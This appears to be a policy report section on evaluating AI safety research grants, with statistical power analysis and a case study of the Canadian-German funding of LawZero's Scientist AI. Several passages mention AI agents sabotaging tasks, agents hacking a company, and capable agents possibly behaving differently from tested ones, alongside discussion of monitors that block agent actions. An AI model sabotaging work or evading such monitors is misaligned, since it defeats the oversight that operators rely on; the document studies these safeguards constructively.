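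Comparing funded projects with rejected ones can overstate the effect of grants, because reviewers pick the applications they think are stronger, and those projects would probably have done better even without the money. Economists reduce this problem with a method called regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. These applicants should be almost equally good, and a small difference in rank decides who gets the money.

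In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied research grants from the US Department of Energy to small businesses. Officials ranked the applicants in each of many competitions and funded as many from the top as the budget allowed. Howell compared companies just above and just below the cutoff. She found that a first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. Winners also obtained more patents and were more likely to earn revenue. The second-stage grants of about $1 million had little or no measurable benefit. This is a reason to test whether large follow-on awards work, though energy companies may respond to money differently from AI safety laboratories.

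In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat compared whole areas of research. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the US, sends proposals to specialist panels and relies heavily on each proposal's rank within its panel. Two proposals with similar scores can therefore have different outcomes because one faced stronger competition, and some research areas received extra money through this kind of luck. Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, about half of them for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

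Howell's method would miss many benefits of that kind, because it compares one applicant with another. If a funded AI safety project publishes a useful tool and the rejected applicants adopt it, the gap between the two groups shrinks even though the grant did more good. Venture capital and patents are also poor measures for AI safety, because they favour work that somebody can sell, some of which may be capability spillover. An evaluator could borrow either design but would need to measure something else, such as independent replication or use by a regulator.

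Rejected applicants can also help officials estimate additionality. A year after the decision, officials could ask the 41 shortlisted teams that the Alignment Project turned down whether they did the work anyway. Suppose that 12 did all of it with other money and ten did half. That would equal 17 full projects, or 41% of the total, so additionality near the funding cutoff would be about 59%. It was probably lower for the best of the 60 winners, since other donors would have wanted to fund them too.

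### Comparing 60 projects with 41

Suppose an evaluator compares the average quality of the 60 funded projects with that of the 41 others, using scores from experts who do not know which projects got money. Projects vary a lot in quality, so the averages would differ somewhat even if the grants had no effect. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how much the scores vary. If scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, about two-thirds of projects typically score between 35 and 65.

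Before they begin, evaluators commonly decide to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, which gives the 1.96 in the formula below. They also commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, which gives the 0.84. The square root represents the random variation in the gap between the two averages, and it shrinks as the groups grow.

smallest difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 2.80 × 0.203 = 0.57 standard deviations

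On the quality scale, 0.57 standard deviations is about 8.5 points. The difference would also have to be large for a yes-or-no result, such as whether a developer used the work. If 20% of the unfunded projects found a user, about 46% of the funded ones would need to find one for the evaluator to detect the difference reliably.

A useful programme could easily have a smaller effect. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, the evaluator would have only about a one in six chance of finding it. Any positive result that passed the 5% test would also overstate the effect at least twofold, because the measured gap has to be at least 0.40 to pass. A ministry should therefore not end a small programme because an evaluator found "no significant difference", or boast about a large measured difference.

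| Projects compared | Smallest difference reliably detected, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 15 just above the funding line and 15 just below | 1.02 |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, 20 funded and 62 shortlisted | 0.72 |
| Alignment Project, 60 funded and 41 shortlisted | 0.57 |
| Four rounds the size of the Alignment Project | 0.28 |
| 393 funded and 393 unfunded | 0.20 |

Using only the projects closest to the funding line makes the comparison fairer but less precise. Comparing the 60 winners with all of the roughly 740 rejected applicants would lower the smallest detectable difference to 0.38, but many of those applicants were ineligible or had much weaker proposals, so an evaluator could easily mistake the reviewers' good judgement for the effect of the money.

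Funders could learn more from small programmes by agreeing to measure results the same way and combining the results of several rounds. They can also score each team's earlier work before awarding the grants. If these scores correlate at 0.6 with later quality, adjusting for them lowers the Alignment Project's figure from 0.57 to about 0.45.

A lottery would solve the problem of fairness. The funder could pay for the best 40 proposals, then draw 20 winners at random from the next 40. Comparing winners with losers after one round would detect only differences of at least 0.89 standard deviations, but four rounds would lower that threshold to 0.44. Reviewers may dislike leaving decisions to chance, though little is lost if they cannot reliably separate the proposals in the middle.

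A single award to a single laboratory offers no such comparison. The Magenta Book suggests other methods for these cases, including process tracing, in which an evaluator tests one explanation of an event against its rivals. For example, a regulator might tighten a rule after a laboratory publishes a test. The evaluator might estimate that the regulator's early drafts would have an 80% chance of citing the test if it caused the change, and a 10% chance if it did not. An evaluator who was 50% confident that the test caused the change would be 89% confident after finding the citation. The result depends on guesses, but other people can see and dispute them.

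### When success is a disaster that does not happen

Critics can object that the public is paying to prevent a disaster, not for quality scores and changed rules. Nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen, so a laboratory could claim credit for every year without one.

The objection is correct that years without a disaster are weak evidence that a programme worked. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 1% a year, and a programme either halved it or did nothing. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is about 82% if the programme did nothing and 90% if it worked. Someone who initially thought both equally likely would, after those 20 years, be only about 53% confident that the programme had worked. By then, the funder would have had to make several more decisions.

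Supporters can reply that engineers rarely wait for disasters to learn whether safety measures work. They test a sprinkler by lighting a small fire. An AI laboratory can plant known acts of sabotage among an agent's tasks and count how many the laboratory's detector finds. The test gives a result in weeks, but it assumes that real sabotage will resemble the planted kind. A more capable agent might behave differently, so the laboratory should repeat the test on each new generation of models.

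Independent replication checks for a simpler problem, that the laboratory is wrong about its own results. The funder should pay for it separately, since few researchers want to spend months checking other people's work. The outside team should use its own models and data where it can, because copying the original steps exactly may also copy a mistake.

In an adversarial test, specialists try to defeat the protection, much as hackers hired by a bank try to break into its systems. A single success disproves a claim that the protection always works, but failures are much less informative. If 40 attempts of the same kind all fail, the true success rate could still be about 7%, and a determined attacker can make thousands of attempts.

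Stop rules set in advance prevent self-deception. After two years of work, the laboratory and the officials who chose it will both be inclined to see a weak result as promising. If they wrote down at the start that a detector catching less than 70% of its targets would not justify more money, they can't quietly decide later that 55% is enough.

These methods only partly answer the objection. They can show that a protection works against known threats and that developers use it, but whether it lowers the risk of disaster remains a judgement. They are better at identifying bad spending. If a detector fails replication and nobody has adopted it, it has almost certainly not made anyone safer, so a funder can stop paying for it without knowing how likely the disaster was.

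### What a justified failure looks like

Good research programmes include projects that fail. If a funder backs ten projects that each have a 10% chance of success, there is about a 35% chance that all ten will fail, even if the funder judged every one correctly. With 60 such projects, the funder should expect six successes, and there is about a 5% chance of two or fewer. An evaluator can therefore learn much more about the funder's judgement from a large group of projects than from one.

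For a single project, the evaluator should look at what people knew when they made each decision. Spending on a project that failed is justified if the question was worth the money, given the odds of success people could reasonably have estimated, and if the experiment was good enough to answer it. The laboratory must also have reported the bad news promptly and published enough for others to avoid the same dead end.

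Suppose a laboratory spends £800,000 of public money on a new way to detect lies by AI models. After nine months it finds that the method works on small models but fails on large ones. It tells the ministry, returns the £400,000 it has not spent and publishes its data, which an outside team confirms. This is a reasonable use of public money. If the laboratory had known about the failure in month three, kept testing small models until the money ran out and published only those results, the spending would not be justified, even though the method is the same.

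Under the Green Book, an option that does not deliver its objectives cannot be value for money. A laboratory that honestly reports that its lie detection method does not work on large models therefore fails this test if the objective was to build a working lie detector, but passes if it was to find out whether the method works on those models. Officials should choose the second wording for early research, but they also need to specify what would count as an answer. Otherwise, any laboratory could claim that it had learned something.

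Even a successful project can be a poor use of public money. A laboratory might deliver an excellent test on time, even though a donor had already offered to pay for all of it.

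## The Canadian and German award to LawZero, tested step by step

LawZero was 15 months old when Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. Canada's half, up to C$150 million, would be three times the C$50 million that the federal budget gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute at its founding, and 150 times the C$1 million that the Government of Canada announced for the Alignment Project in July 2025. Ministers have explained in general terms why they chose LawZero, but outsiders can so far check few of the details.

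### From launch to announcement

LawZero grew out of Mila, the Montréal AI institute that Bengio also founded. It became a nonprofit corporation in May 2025, and Bengio launched it publicly on 3 June. McIntyre (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*, reported that funders including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had given it US$30 million. Later that month LawZero had just over 15 researchers. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*, it then hired Sam Ramadori, who had run a company that makes AI for heating and cooling buildings. Ramadori became executive director and Bengio scientific director, and the two share the presidency.

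The Gates Foundation followed with a grant in August 2025 to help LawZero develop benchmarks and algorithms. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero did not disclose the amount but said it had raised more than US$35 million in total. The grant was therefore probably no more than a few million dollars.

On 14 February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration of intent on AI in Munich. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation under the declaration. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026) reports that five days later, in New Delhi, Solomon revealed that Ottawa had signed a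 letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. LawZero was starting to raise money for more than 200 staff, but could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total. A news summary, The Gentle Light's *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, cites an unnamed source who put the sum under discussion at more than $100 million.

Both ministers announced the award of up to C$300 million on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. The AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute puts Germany's half at €100 million, which implies an exchange rate of C$1.50 to the euro. If Germany has promised a sum in euros, a 5% change in that rate would change the Canadian-dollar value of its half by C$7.5 million.

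### What LawZero plans to build

Most leading AI models can act as agents, which pursue a goal by taking one action after another. LawZero wants Scientist AI to have no goals or memory of its own and only to make honest predictions about the world. It would first be used to check actions proposed by other developers' agents. According to Jonathan Barry's *How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, November 2026), which strongly favours the project, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is above a set limit.

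Suppose an agent managing a hospital's computers proposes to delete some old backups. Scientist AI might estimate the chance of serious harm at 3%, perhaps because the newer backups are incomplete. If the hospital has set the limit at 1%, the agent cannot go ahead. The hospital could in principle run this check without help from the company that built the agent, because it can see the commands the agent sends to its computers.

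LawZero had published a safety case for its approach by July 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The money is meant to pay for a larger international research team, an office in Berlin and computing capacity in Canada. LawZero is arranging the computing with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Riehl reports that LawZero wants it to do research at scale and to keep its infrastructure and expertise in Canada. The German ministry intends its half for research and development at the German site, so Canada or private donors will presumably pay for most of the computing in Canada.

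The length of the award affects how much LawZero could spend on computing, as some invented figures show. If 200 staff cost an average of C$250,000 each a year, including offices and other overheads, LawZero would spend C$50 million a year on them. This would leave C$100 million of the award for computing over four years, but nothing over six. The German half is also large for a new office. Spread over five years, it could pay for 100 people at €200,000 each a year, about half of the planned workforce.

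### What outsiders can check

In the table, "unclear" means that press reports do not settle the point. The governments may hold, or may already have published, a document that does.

| Matter | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero became a Canadian nonprofit corporation in May 2025 | documented | Government of Canada |
| The two governments' declaration identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation | documented | Government of Canada |
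| Canada signed a letter of intent | announced, terms unclear | Hemmadi |
| LawZero will receive up to C$300 million | announced | LawZero |
| Germany will pay half, for work at the German site | announced | Unternehmen-Heute |
| LawZero will set up computing in Canada with Hypertec and 5C | announced, price unclear | Riehl |
| Final funding agreements, budget lines and payment dates | unclear | |
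| Expert reviews of LawZero's proposal | unclear | |
| Milestones and grounds for stopping payment | unclear | |

Canada's federal register should eventually settle some of these points. If the department signed a grant or contribution agreement by the end of September, it had to publish an entry by 30 October. For an agreement signed between October and December, the deadline is 30 January 2027. A missing entry in early December would suggest only that the department had not signed by the end of September.

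The German federal budget is the first place to check, because a ministry normally needs the Bundestag's authorisation there before it can commit money for future years. The budget should show whether the digital ministry can promise this much, but it may not name LawZero, because one line can cover many projects. Members of the German and Canadian parliaments can also put written questions to their governments about the award.

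### Need and additionality

LawZero plausibly needed more money, but it is harder to establish that the money had to be public. The roughly US$35 million it had raised could not have paid for 200 staff and its own computing for long. Governments may have been the only funders willing to pay extra for a computer in Canada and an office in Berlin. Solomon told the conference that no country could take on such a project alone. This supports sharing the cost between governments, but it does not show that donors would have refused to pay.

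Donors were giving far more in 2026 than in earlier years, and Coefficient Giving alone approved US$160 million for one new alignment organisation. LawZero has a famous founder and had already attracted funding from Schmidt and the Gates Foundation. In Germany, on the day of the award, the technology investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million over three to seven years to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to a release distributed by EQS-Media (2026). There is no sign that Beckers intended any of it for LawZero, but his pledge equals half of Germany's contribution.

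The best evidence of the public money's additionality would be the results of the fundraising campaign that LawZero began in February. Additionality was probably high if donors had offered only C$30 million by September, but low if they had offered C$200 million and then withdrew it once ministers stepped in. The governments should have asked LawZero for these figures, because in the earlier break-even example a drop in additionality from 60% to 10% meant the project had to reduce the risk six times as much.

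### Route and selection

The legal form of the award is unclear. The German half is probably a grant, since AFP calls the money a *Förderung*, the usual word for public funding. Canada would normally use a contribution agreement for a payment this large. Either form suits open-ended research better than a contract would.

LawZero's plan to release products complicates the German half of the award. EU state aid rules are unlikely to be an obstacle to funding research that LawZero publishes for everyone, but they could become one if it sells a guardrail in competition with security companies.

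The governments seem to have chosen LawZero without an open competition. Press reports mention no call for proposals, and the ministers singled out LawZero in February, seven months before they announced a sum. Canada's letter of intent has the same drawback as its memorandum with Cohere, because it committed the government politically before rivals could respond.

*Canada's AI Efforts in 2025*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, reports that companies had to answer a public call to get between C$100,000 and C$5 million from another Canadian programme, the AI Compute Access Fund. LawZero could not have applied, because the fund accepts only for-profit companies. That was a good reason to fund LawZero another way, but not to award up to 60 times the fund's maximum without competition.

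The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) describes a broader form of cooperation, a joint programme led by Canada's National Research Council and Germany's research ministry to support research projects in quantum computing and sensing. The governments could have set up a similar programme for AI safety, with LawZero as one applicant.

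The strongest outside evidence in LawZero's favour is that the Alignment Project funded Scientist AI after an open competition. But Bengio advised the fund, and its grants were usually worth no more than £1 million. Reviewers who think an idea deserves £1 million may not think it deserves C$300 million. Before committing the full sum, the governments should have asked several experts without ties to Bengio to review the larger plan. If they did, publishing a summary of the reviews would answer much of the criticism.

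### Conditions

The words "up to" suggest that the governments can pay less than the full amount, but it is unclear what would make them do so. Payment may depend on agreed milestones, or the governments may have set a ceiling on the costs they will repay.

This award needs a stricter rule on capability spillover than most. LawZero's stated aim is AI that is both "safe and capable", and Scientist AI has to understand the world well to predict what a capable agent's actions will do. Someone who obtained a powerful prediction system could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The agreement should therefore require an outside review before LawZero releases a model or starts a very large training run.

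It should also cover payments between LawZero and organisations close to its leaders. Bengio founded both LawZero and Mila, and many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila. Research contracts between the two may be sensible, but someone with no role at either organisation should approve them. At SDTC, the Canadian clean technology foundation, written rules on conflicts failed partly because directors did not follow them, so the funders should check LawZero's larger payments themselves.

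### Audit

State auditors in both countries should be able to examine the award if Canada pays its half through a grant or contribution agreement. But an auditor who sees only one country's accounts could miss double charging. For example, if a researcher spends six months in Montréal and six in Berlin, LawZero could charge each government for nine months of her salary, a total of 18 months' pay for one year's work. The governments can prevent this by requiring one set of project accounts for both sites and letting the two auditors share their findings. They should also require Hypertec and 5C to open their records on LawZero's computing, because Canada's auditor may otherwise see only LawZero's copies of the invoices.

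### Measures of success

The clearest public target is to demonstrate working products in 2027. That target is easy to meet, since LawZero can choose the task. A more useful test would measure how many harmful actions Scientist AI stops and how much harmless work it interrupts.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A version of Scientist AI that catches 95% of the dangerous actions and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous actions and miss five, but it would also block about 1,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its alarms would be false, and the company might well raise the threshold for blocking or switch the system off. If false alarms fell to 0.01% of harmless actions, about half of the alarms would be real. The funders should set targets for both detection and false alarms before LawZero runs the tests,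 and an outside team should write the test cases.

Canada and Germany should also compare Scientist AI with the best monitoring software a company can get without it. ARIA planned to build a similar gatekeeper, then cancelled an £18 million award because general AI progress was overtaking the work. Canada and Germany are promising far more money, so they have a stronger reason to decide in advance how much outside progress would lead them to stop funding the work. A day after the LawZero award, Thomas Jarzombek of Germany's digital ministry played down hopes of simple solutions to the dangers of AI, according to rbb (2026). His ministry could act on that caution by setting a test that Scientist AI could fail.

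### Safety or industrial policy

Wildberger presents LawZero's work as an alternative to autonomous agents that people may be unable to control. That is a serious reason to fund it, especially since agents run by OpenAI hacked another company in the summer of 2026. Barry adds that a few American companies have so far shaped the future of AI, and that Canadians would benefit from technology accountable to their own institutions. A government that wants to check foreign AI models needs people and computers that a foreign company cannot withdraw.

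A sceptic could still object that this is industrial policy presented as safety. Solomon said in September that the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". LawZero was a small part of the February declaration, which was mainly about computing, commercialisation and skills. Wildberger welcomed the declaration as a way to expand opportunities for German companies.

The ministers were open about both aims, but having two makes the award harder to judge. If LawZero hires 200 people and fills a Canadian data centre but Scientist AI does not work, a minister can still call the award a success for the economy. The governments could avoid this by stating how much extra they are paying for location. If computing that costs C$100 million in Canada could be rented abroad for C$80 million, the extra C$20 million pays for location rather than safety research, though it may be worth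 paying for security.

### One laboratory and one approach

Bengio is one of the most cited researchers in the world, and few scientists could recruit a team as easily. He has also been thinking about this problem longer than most people who might now apply for public money. A large, stable award lets such a team train its own models, which a series of small grants would not.

But the governments are putting a lot of money behind one unproven approach. C$300 million could have paid for about 1,800 one-year grants the size of those CIFAR gave the four Canadian alignment projects. The field probably does not have 1,800 good projects, so a more realistic alternative would be to give ten laboratories C$30 million each. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. A single laboratory with all the money would need a 65% chance of success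 to match that.

The comparison depends on whether C$30 million is enough for a serious attempt. If an approach works only with very large models, ten laboratories might all fail because none could afford one, and concentrating the money would be better. LawZero could test this early by measuring how much Scientist AI improves as it gets larger, and paying in stages would let the governments see the result before committing the whole sum. A steep improvement would make the case for paying the rest of the C$300 million much stronger, but if the improvement is small, the governments could spend some of the remaining money on other methods.

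### Money for computing companies

Some of the award is likely to end up with Hypertec and 5C. A critic could fairly ask why these two companies should benefit, whether others offered a lower price, and who will own any machines that LawZero pays for. The choice may have been sensible, because LawZero wanted Canadian providers and there are few. But a private nonprofit may not have to follow government purchasing rules when it spends a grant, so the funding agreement has to require competing quotes.

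Ownership matters because AI chips lose value quickly. If LawZero buys C$60 million of equipment and the award ends after three years, the agreement should specify whether LawZero keeps the machines, sells them or lets other researchers use them. Renting would avoid this problem, but LawZero would have no equipment when the award ended. Canada could also offer LawZero time on the public supercomputer it is funding, but that machine may not be ready in time. Publishing the price per chip-hour would let outsiders compare the options.

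### Can a nonprofit be insulated from its funders?

LawZero has said it is a nonprofit so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures", which it believes could compromise safety. Nonprofit status gives some protection from the market. LawZero has no shareholders who can demand profits, and nobody can buy control of it and change its purpose. It may still face commercial pressure, since it plans to release products and will need organisations to use them. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero as having "startup vibes" and a desire to grow quickly.

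Being a nonprofit gives LawZero no comparable protection from governments. At the exchange rate Barry uses for its launch money, LawZero had raised about C$47 million from donors by August 2025. If the governments pay the full C$300 million and nobody else gives anything, they will have supplied about 86% of the total, or 43% each. Having two government funders is safer than having one, but Germany ties its half to work at the German site, so LawZero could not easily use that money to save jobs in Montréal if Canada withdrew.

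There is no evidence that either government has interfered with LawZero's research, but a conflict could arise. Canada has an agreement to explore uses of Cohere's models in the public service, and Scientist AI might detect serious dangers in how one of those models behaves. LawZero's managers would then have to publish a finding that embarrassed the minister responsible for much of their budget. Even if Solomon welcomed the warning, a later minister might not, and the managers would know that when deciding how strongly to word it.

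Barry regards LawZero's answerability to public institutions as one of its strengths, which is hard to reconcile with complete insulation from government. An organisation spending C$300 million of public money should not be completely insulated anyway. Ministers and auditors need the power to question its costs, check its results and stop paying for work that fails, but not to delay an unwelcome paper, choose which models LawZero examines or end the award without giving a reason. The funding agreements can set these limits. If Canada and Germany publish those clauses, outsiders will be able to judge LawZero's independence without relying on its legal form.
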